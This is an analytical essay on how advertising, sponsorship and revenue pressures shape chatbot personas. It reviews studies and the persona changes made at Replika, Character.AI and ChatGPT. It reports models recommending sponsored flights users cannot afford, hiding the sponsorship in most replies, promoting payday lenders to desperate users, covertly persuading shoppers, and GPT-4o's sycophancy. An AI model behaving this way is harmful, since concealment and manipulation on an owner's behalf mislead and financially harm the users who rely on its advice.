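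Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The baseline α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how strongly the cost to the user affects its recommendations, and γ is how strongly the owner's commission does. An extra $600 is 10% of the wealth of someone with $6,000 but 0.3% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer user. Most models responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. They behaved like employees who follow a suggestion unless it would clearly hurt the customer. But when users could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

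In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of cases. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the alternative left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least willing to recommend sponsors in the first experiment, left it out of about 98% of such replies, although it always gave the price. A persona can therefore protect the user's money without being fully open about its owner's interests.

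When told to put the customer first, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An owner that puts a sponsorship instruction and a safeguard in the same prompt needs to test them together.

### What a comparison table can fix

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53% of the time. When the user's message also asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice, the rates fell to 1% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

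The title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rate for the open models to 2.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a clear rule, which is easy when price is what matters. Someone choosing a therapist or a school has no such rule to give. Users must also suspect that the advice needs checking, and they have little reason to when they trust the persona.

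The exact rates are uncertain because three AI judges scored the same replies from the open models differently. They put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about concealment, which one judge found in 5% of replies and another in 34%. The comparison request had nearly the same effect whichever judge scored the replies.

The GPT-3.5 baselines from Maier and colleagues (0.81) and Wu and colleagues (0.86) are probably on different scales, although Maier and colleagues present them as a close match. The 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while the original baselines all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. Other results support the replication better. All ten open models favoured sponsors more often with wealthy users. For GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, while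 raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

The most serious failure involved people in financial distress, who need money right away and would get little use from a comparison table. When instructed in the system prompt to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. This instruction was stronger than the hint about airlines, so the result partly measures obedience. But a stable character should still refuse to send a desperate person to a predatory lender.

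### Selling in conversation

Critics of chatbot advertising worry most about persuasion. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether this extends to shopping, in two experiments with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and let each participant choose a real Kindle book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance.

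Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
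|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose them at nearly three times the rate on the search page. Labels and a warning lowered the chatbot's rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from no benefit to a fall of about 12 points. Many people who knew that the chatbot was promoting products still took its advice.

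Salvi and colleagues then let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, to test whether persuasion had left them with books they valued less. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

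This is evidence against assuming that every successful sales pitch harms the buyer, but the test was mild. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and nobody paid for them. The result may not apply to a sponsored flight that costs twice as much as the alternatives. A choice between a book and a dollar also can't measure how people would feel about an adviser they had relied on for months.

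The five models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, although they included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had been among the most resistant to the hint about airlines. A trained character may reduce the effect of an owner's suggestion but give little protection against a direct order. The models may also have complied because steering a reader towards one book rather than another does the reader almost no harm.

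OpenAI's labels on Sponsored Agents show users that a business is behind the conversation, but the experiment suggests that such labels do little to make a chatbot less persuasive. Users who click on an ad may be more guarded than the participants were, because they have chosen to talk to a seller.

### What a limit on advertising would cost

Advertising also pays for the service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that offers several plans and sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Better quality costs more to provide but makes the ads more valuable, because a more capable AI can match them better to what the user wants. Advertising reduces the value users get from that quality, whether by biasing answers, weakening trust or making people reluctant to share information.

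The company doesn't know how much each user values quality, and this explains why it might neglect people who would pay only a little. A good cheap plan tempts users away from the expensive one. The model represents this with a "virtual value":

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here θ is how much a user values quality, F(θ) is the share of users whose value is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, which is negative below 0.5. A company funded only by subscriptions would then offer nothing useful to the half of its users who value quality least. Advertising income can make it worthwhile to serve some of them.

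Advertising can raise the price of the ad-free plan. When a company offers plans with some ads between the free plan and the ad-free one, it makes these middle plans worse than they would be without ads. Ad-free subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

A cap on advertising therefore has costs as well as benefits. In a simplified, invented case, let the amount of advertising a run from 0 to 1. Advertising pays for quality of 10a but spoils a share of that quality equal to 0.8a, which leaves the user with:

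10a × (1 − 0.8a)

A complete ban leaves the user with nothing, unlimited advertising gives 10 × 0.2 = 2, and a cap at half gives 5 × 0.6 = 3. Ji and colleagues find in their fuller model that an intermediate cap can be best for consumers as a whole. They don't estimate what a real cap should be, and the company in their model has no competitors.

Their measure of advertising combines labelled ads with biased answers, which an owner can control separately. A rule that keeps ads out of answers could preserve much of the income and reduce the damage per ad, but it wouldn't eliminate the damage. In a survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

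### The pressure that separation leaves

Participants in these experiments chose sponsored books far more often when the chatbot argued for them than when it only listed them first. Keeping ads separate from answers protects a persona against this effect, the strongest in the experiments. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. But users might not notice a biased answer, so their trust is weak evidence that answers are unbiased.

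Brands can also influence a chatbot's answer without paying its owner. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes how TIME magazine creates articles for AI systems to read, including information that brands pay to supply. If a chatbot draws on such an article, its recommendation can omit the "sponsored" label. Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material. OpenAI could follow its rule and still pass on a paid message unless it also blocks the material.

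A persona's questions can matter as much as its answers. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asked the shopper one question. A separate model, which was not given the sponsor's identity, then recommended one of two products. When the assistant asked about the sponsored product's main strength and not its rival's, the model recommended the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after a neutral question. Telling the assistant only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed nothing. The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, so the experiment shows how such influence could work but not that any company uses it.

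Advertising also changes which conversations are profitable. Longer conversations offer more places for ads, which strengthens the existing reasons to train for engagement. A discussion of holiday plans can attract bids from advertisers, while a conversation about depression costs money to run and, under OpenAI's rules, should carry no ads. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), some advertisers can now specify phrases that they don't want their ads to appear near, and OpenAI is developing ways to assess whether conversations suit a brand. An owner that depended on advertising income would have reasons to prefer a persona that talks readily about purchases and avoids upsetting subjects. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has acted on such reasons.

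Such a preference could enter when a company chooses which version of a model to release. OpenAI chose its April 2025 update partly because it brought users back, and an owner could choose the version that earns the most from ads. No advertiser would have paid for a particular answer, so Altman's promise, read literally, would still hold. OpenAI's broader rule that ads do not influence answers ought to forbid this, but outsiders can't see which figures the company consults before a release.

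They can test part of the rule. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention changes the likelihood that a persona recommends a product. Because free users of ChatGPT can turn ads off, a tester could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with ads on and accounts with ads off, then compare how often the advertised products appear in the answers. A clear difference would be strong evidence that the separation between ads and answers had failed. But the test would miss any influence of advertising income on the choice of model, because both sets of accounts would get the same altered persona.

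## Chatbots whose personality changed, and the reasons given

Outsiders can see what changed in a persona and when, and compare that with the reason the company gave. Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT have the fullest public histories.

### Replika and erotic roleplay

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, first built a chatbot as a memorial to a friend who had died. Replika followed about a year later as a companion for anyone who wanted one. By early 2023, users could pay its owner, Luka, $69.99 a year to designate their Replika as a romantic partner and have voice calls with it, Tong wrote in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Reuters, March 2023). Luka's advertisements promised "NSFW pics" (not suitable for work) and "hot roleplay", according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who was by then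 running another chatbot company, told Tong that Luka embraced sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda denied that Replika had lured users with promises of sex.

In early February 2023, Replikas stopped taking part in erotic roleplay. When a user suggested something explicit, the chatbot changed the subject or replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka had installed new filters without telling anyone. Travis Butterworth, who had "married" a Replika named Lily Rose in the app, told Tong that she was now "a shell of her former self".

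Some users said that ordinary conversation had also got worse. A Luka representative told PC Gamer that the company had fixed several bugs in the filters and was moving to a more advanced conversation model. A user whose companion became colder therefore couldn't tell whether the filters, a bug or the new model had caused the change.

Kuyda gave safety as the reason. The Decoder reported her saying that, with more powerful models, the company couldn't offer unfiltered conversation and make it safe for everyone. According to Motherboard, users had complained since 2021 that their Replikas pressed them for unwanted sexual roleplay, and some said this happened after they had told the app they were underage. In the same month as the change, Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika's use of personal data, citing risks to minors and weak age checks, according to IAPP, an association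 of privacy professionals. Kuyda said that neither the Italian order nor investors had influenced the decision.

Sexual content sold subscriptions for Luka, but it could also alarm regulators and put off investors. Andrew Artz, a venture capitalist, told Tong that many leading funds won't invest in pornography because they fear for their reputation. By July, according to Kahn (2023) in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, Kuyda was saying that the change was necessary to make the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for most users. Replika then claimed 500,000 paying subscribers, compared with 250,000 in March. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and they don't show that the filters caused any growth, but they suggest that Luka could withstand losing its angriest customers.

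In late March, Luka partly reversed the change by letting anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the January model. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give these users "their partners back exactly the way they were". Accounts differ on whether this restored erotic roleplay. Reuters, in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, described the return of a more sexual version, and Butterworth found that Lily Rose was immediately sexual again. But Mann, in *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'*, reports that Kuyda told Insider that Replika would still not support erotic content, and that the outlet corrected its story. The likely explanation is that the January model still behaved as before, but Luka no longer offered that behaviour as a feature.

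The day after announcing the restoration, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. One day was too short to show how many wanted to, because some had not yet heard of the option and others had already left. Luka never offered newer users the choice and instead launched Blush, a separate app for romantic and sexual relationships. This let the company serve that demand without attaching it to the Replika name.

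### Character.AI's filters, tests and age limits

Character.AI's users create and share a vast number of characters. The company controls the models and filters behind them, so one change to either can alter every character at once.

In early 2023 Character.AI removed pornographic content from its app, according to Tong. Soon afterwards it raised money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at a valuation of about $1 billion. The amount raised was more than $200 million according to Tong's source, or $150 million according to later coverage. The order of events fits Artz's remark about investors, but it doesn't prove that the company removed the content to win the funding. Character.AI told Reuters that it had never supported pornographic content.

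Users may learn little about a change, as the next episode shows. In late June 2024, many reported that their characters had become curt, repetitive and forgetful. One user said that several versions of a character from the game *Baldur's Gate 3* had become interchangeable after a few weeks of being better than ever. Others complained that a filter now interrupted stories with no sexual content. A spokesperson told 404 Media, for its article *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, that the company hadn't made any "major changes" but was always running tests, and that some users might have been included in one.

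If that explanation is right, Character.AI experimented on some people's companions without telling them. The experiment would also explain characters that improved for a few weeks and then got worse, but so would ordinary variation and users' changing expectations. The company had a strong interest in cheaper replies because it was answering about 20,000 queries a second, though it said that an hour of conversation cost it less than one cent. There is no public evidence that a cheaper model caused the complaints.

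Later changes had clearer causes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of changes to AI companions, describes several of them. In 2024 Character.AI deleted characters from other companies' stories after intellectual-property claims. It also gave teenagers a version that restricted romantic and mature conversation. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then.

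A company that bars minors loses users, so it isn't doing this to increase engagement. Barring them does reduce the risk of further lawsuits, which a company can want for its finances as well as for its young users. No one can separate these two motives using the public record.

By May 2026 Character.AI had also introduced a new model, PipSqueak 2. In the company's own feedback thread, users said that characters had become less conversational and no longer matched their earlier personalities, and many preferred the older models. The model generating a character's replies could change even if the character's creator had not edited its name or written description.

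### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify ChatGPT by replacing the menu of models with one system that would choose between fast and slow answers. Many users did not want a simpler menu. They described GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI restored it only for paying users.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI had a commercial interest in satisfying them, because they could cancel. Free users who missed GPT-4o just as much had no subscription to cancel, although they could now buy one.

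Restoring GPT-4o didn't give subscribers back everything they had lost. OpenAI routed distressed conversations to reasoning models, and Do and colleagues report that some users complained of losing their preferred model when they most wanted it. OpenAI was protecting people in distress, and perhaps itself. But for users who valued GPT-4o as a confidant, the routing removed part of the persona, even though the model was still offered under the same name.

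OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier after users complained that it was cold, and in December 2025 it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Tech Digest. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it did not bring the model back for subscribers. Business customers who had built GPT-4o into custom versions of ChatGPT could keep using it there until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help article.

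OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because the newer models now had the improvements its users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose the model, and OpenAI didn't say whether the 0.1% was a share of those customers or of all users. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 had the option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose it. Either percentage is small, but OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the retirement could still disappoint a great many people.

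Cost is another motive. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every extra model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring, and that retiring one can free computing capacity. OpenAI gave a similar reason, saying that retiring models lets it focus on the ones most people use.

OpenAI's announcement cited usage and did not mention safety, although the company had good safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, and Kirgis and colleagues found it much more prone to harmful behaviour than GPT-5. Users disliked the difference between the models. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength, partly because of added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship people had formed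 with GPT-4o. Luka had also given only one reason, safety, for a change with obvious commercial implications, so a company's stated reason can be true but incomplete.

### ChatGPT's changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner after GPT-4o had gone. Its release notes describe six changes to the tone or style of its everyday "Instant" models in the first half of 2026:

| Date | Model | What OpenAI said would change |
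|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational by default, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better tone in follow-ups and fewer teasers |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
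| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at advice, planning and shopping, and more adaptable when users push back |

The persona became more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. A speaker can be both, but the speed of the change shows how easily an owner can change a manner that users take for a character. The table also covers three different models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June. It now says a model will generally stay available for 90 days after its successor appears.

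User preference is the usual explanation. In the March note, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that standard benchmarks don't always detect problems in these areas. None of the six notes mentions revenue. Most of the changes look like improvements users might want in any assistant, and fewer teasers could even shorten conversations.

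The June update is harder to classify. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, its most-used model at the time, would adapt when users pushed back "instead of repeating its original approach". Adapting is good judgement if the user has clarified a request but sycophancy if the user is wrong, and the note gives no test results that would show which the update produced. In August OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which suggests that it saw a need to limit how far the model adapts.

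OpenAI said the same update would make ChatGPT's answers about products and local businesses more useful. ChatGPT had shown advertisements since February, so better shopping answers could both help users and increase OpenAI's advertising income. A description such as "more useful" therefore can't establish why an owner made a change, though the shared benefit isn't evidence that advertising prompted this one.

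### A catalogue of thirty disruptions

Three famous cases might be unrepresentative, because journalists write about the changes that cause the most trouble. In September 2026, Do and colleagues published a broader catalogue of disruptions, which they define as changes by the platform that disturb relationships users already have with an AI companion.

The researchers began with 152 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They searched Google and Google News for each app's name together with words such as "update", "retire", "ban" and "limit". They also searched for companion services that had shut down and might have vanished from the store. They considered only events from November 2022 onwards that an official statement or news report confirmed. To exclude routine updates, they also required evidence that users had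 reacted badly, unless users had lost access to the companion altogether.

The search found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental-health chatbots and a robot. The other three were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's assistant, Pi.

Two researchers tested draft categories on ten events, revised them and then coded all 30. They recorded the type of change separately from the reasons for it, because the same type of change could have different causes. They assigned each event one type but could list several reasons, which they took from company announcements and news coverage.

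| What changed | Events | Safety or regulation | Commercial or organisational | Product development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, persona or model | 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Limits on the amount of use or stored history | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Limits on what users and companions may discuss | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A new or altered model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of one means of access, such as an iPhone app | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
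| Removal of a feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 11 | 5 |

The reasons add up to 31 because one withdrawal had both a safety reason and a commercial one.

These figures seem to count against the idea that owners re-tune personas for revenue. Half of the events had a safety or regulatory reason, and only 11 had a commercial or organisational one. Of those 11, six were withdrawals, mostly closures of whole services, five were limits on use, and none was a change to the model. On this evidence, the most visible commercial threat to a persona is that its owner runs out of money. Embodied, for example, closed the service behind Moxie, a companion robot for children, after a funding round collapsed.

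Limits on use can still affect the companion a user knows. The app Chai experimented with showing only the last 14 days of a conversation, and users objected, saying they resumed older exchanges. A companion that keeps its manner and values but loses the record of a year's conversations is less recognisable to the user who had them.

### Why the count doesn't clear revenue

The catalogue records the reasons that companies stated or journalists reported. The only removed feature it lists is Replika's erotic roleplay, and Do and colleagues attribute the removal only to safety and regulation. But Kahn reports that Kuyda linked the change to commercial acceptability, so another reader could reasonably have recorded a commercial reason too. Do and colleagues report how well their two coders agreed on other judgements, but give no agreement figure for the reasons.

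A change classed as "product development" can also have a commercial motive that the label leaves out. The catalogue places OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in that category, as an attempt to improve the model's behaviour. That was a fair description from outside, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the decision to release the update was based partly on how often users returned. The internal history of this event is the best known, and the other three model changes may or may not have similar histories.

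Safety and revenue also overlap. Do and colleagues count third-party demands, including app-store policies and claims over copyrighted characters, as safety or regulation. Meeting these demands also helps a company keep its app-store customers and avoid copyright lawsuits. But at least one of the 15 events is hard to explain by revenue. The catalogue lists the company behind Yara AI, a mental-health chatbot, as having discontinued it on its own safety judgement.

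The most serious problem is that the catalogue includes only changes that drew documented complaints. It therefore omits any re-tuning that made a persona more flattering and that users enjoyed. Suppose owners make 90 updates to increase engagement and 10 restrictions to reduce legal risk. If 2% of the updates and 80% of the restrictions provoke complaints, the catalogue will contain about two updates and eight restrictions. Restrictions will seem more common, even though 90% of the changes were made to increase engagement.

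The real figures suggest an omission of this kind. Do and colleagues found only four model changes on 19 platforms in more than three years, and two of those were the April 2025 update and PipSqueak 2. OpenAI alone announced six adjustments to ChatGPT's tone or style between January and June 2026, so most of them must be missing from that count. The engagement-raising Meta releases that Nie and colleagues described are very probably missing too. Those updates are the best place to look for the influence of revenue, but a search for disruptions would miss them.

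The catalogue therefore suggests only that when an owner removes something users value and can name, the public explanation is usually safety, law or the failure of a business. How often revenue shapes smaller changes is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to sample updates whether or not anyone complained, test the persona before and after each one, and learn which results the company used to approve the update.

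### Distress after a disruption

Do and colleagues also measured what happened in users' online communities. For 19 of the 30 events, they found a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it.

Software classified each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thinking and loneliness, and a word list scored the emotional qualities of language about grief. The researchers then compared each day's results with what they would have expected without the disruption. In simplified form, their model for day *t* is:

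expected level = baseline + trend × *t* + control forums + θ + ψ × *t*

The last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption, when *t* is 0. Here θ is the jump on that day, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The control forums, which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, help remove the effects of events unrelated to AI companions, such as a bad week in the news.

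For a disruption with an average level of risk, three kinds of distress rose immediately:

| Expression in posts | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |

These changes are relative, so if 100 posts in 10,000 had shown signs of suicidal thinking before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the number to about 111. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and the one for suicidal expression includes a slight decrease. Emotional arousal in language about grief probably rose too. Depression and loneliness did not reliably increase on average.

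The increase in stress faded after an initial jump of 0.056 on the model's logarithmic scale. The trend then fell by 0.0038 a day. At that rate, stress would return to its earlier path after about 15 days (0.056 / 0.0038), just beyond the period the researchers observed. The estimate of the decline is also uncertain.

The effects varied with the kind of disruption. Do and colleagues compared events that removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, with events that left it available. After the first kind, the immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% greater (interval 10% to 91%), and the rise in loneliness was 35% greater. The rise in loneliness was also 49% greater when a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a time. Advance notice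 made no clear difference to the immediate response, although an experiment that Do and colleagues cite found that a warning reduced feelings of loss.

These results describe communities and can't show that any individual became ill. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. The classifiers work from words and short phrases, so a post accusing a company of killing someone's companion might be classified as suicidal when its writer is only furious. Most kinds of event entered the catalogue only if users had objected, so the average overstates the effect of an ordinary update. With 19 events, comparisons between groups rest on few cases, and other news about a platform could have contributed to the effect measured for any event.

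Users' distress is also a poor guide to whether a change has damaged a persona's values. Do and colleagues rated the withdrawal of GPT-4o as a serious break in users' relationships because a model users could identify had gone. They rated the April 2025 update, which had made ChatGPT markedly less honest, as a minor break because the same model and features remained.

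## Whether users' reactions restrain the owner

Upsetting users restrains an owner only if the owner also loses something. Users can cancel, demand refunds, complain in public or move to a rival. If they complain loudly but keep paying, the owner loses very little.

### What users feel they have lost

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of why removing erotic roleplay hurt Replika's users so much. It attributes the hurt to "identity discontinuity", the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual.

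On average, 101 Replika users recruited through Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika at 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, but to be equally disappointed by losing either.

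The researchers then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change in February 2023. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 (0.1% of the total) to 321 (3.3%), and posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. Negative posts increased far more than they had in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update, so neither the season nor routine complaints about updates are a likely cause. But the number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of the later posts may have come from people who hadn't posted before. A demand for a refund on Reddit also doesn't show that Luka lost the money.

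Two experiments tested cause and effect more directly. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion would think and act as before, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Mourning averaged 8 points without a change and 51 with the cold companion. People who felt that the companion had lost its identity valued the updated app less. In the study's statistical model, that feeling accounted for a drop of about 37 points in the app's value.

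Some participants also read that they could return to the original companion. This offer reduced mourning over the cold companion from 51 points to 39, which supports Luka's decision to bring back its January model but suggests that the damage was only partly reversible. When the companion hadn't changed, the offer raised mourning from 8 points to 16, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference.

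Users can feel a sense of loss even when an update improves their companion. In the other experiment, 302 users imagined no change, a companion that understood language better, or one that could talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once. Mourning averaged 14, 21 and 40 points respectively, although people in both upgrade groups agreed that the app had become more capable. Participants in these experiments only imagined the updates, so an owner can't use the results to estimate how many real customers would leave.

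Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a later paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by De Freitas's team, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. The posts came from the 30 days before and after each of two events, the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and about 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

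The larger rise for Replika fits the app's focus on intimacy. But OpenAI had advertised its update beforehand and Luka hadn't, so the lack of warning could also explain the difference. De Freitas cautions that these words are not clinical assessments, and expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, around GPT-4o's removal and return. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described relying on the model for work or other tasks, and some posts expressed both attachment and reliance.

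Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights (28% versus 15%). The rate was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these, too few for a reliable figure. Posts that complained about choice did not clearly express more grief. An owner might therefore avoid some of the anger by leaving the old model available, even if users mourned it just as much when the owner eventually removed it.

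Lai explains the protest using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change a company's behaviour). Users who believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT couldn't take it elsewhere, so they had only voice. Lai found few stories of people moving to another service.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Only 2.3% of the usable posts were mainly about alternatives. Yet in 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Among posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46%, continued access in 42%, and compensation or another specific remedy in 1%. These percentages are provisional because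 Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, with one human coder and 200 posts.

Neither collection represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't care, had little reason to use the hashtag. Those who used it were writing for an audience and may have exaggerated their feelings. Neither study measured how many people cancelled.

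Still, Wu's timeline suggests that loud protest isn't enough. Posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, at a higher level than in the previous August. OpenAI had reversed its decision within days in August, but it went ahead in February, when, by its own figures, very few users still chose the model. The volume of protest alone can't explain the difference. The number of customers at risk is a more plausible explanation, though two episodes can't establish the cause.

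### Saving or moving a companion

When a chatbot changes, many users try to undo the change themselves. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Disruptions rarely ended these relationships. Participants kept "memory documents" about their shared history, wrote custom instructions describing the companion, and repeated familiar phrases to bring back its old manner. One used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safety restrictions.

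For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found similar methods. About 17% of the posts dealt with model updates and loss. One user suggested asking a companion to describe its own style in detail, then saving the description as "voice DNA" to use with later models. Another had applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o. Dramatic stories tend to rank highest, so such devotion may be unusual even on that forum.

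Some users try to become independent of the owner. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one who copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. Several of Lee's participants moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer by copying over the memory logs and instructions. One reported that the companion said all the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic".

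Moving a companion to another service can preserve its name, history and much of its tone. Its judgement is harder to copy, because the new model's training largely determines how it behaves in situations that its instructions don't cover. A companion that corrected its user's mistakes on the old service might stop doing so on the new one, while sounding much the same.

A user who spends a weekend restoring a companion's old voice is still a subscriber, so the owner sees continued use in its figures. But a user who has learned to move a companion to another service can credibly threaten to leave.

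### What a good reputation is worth

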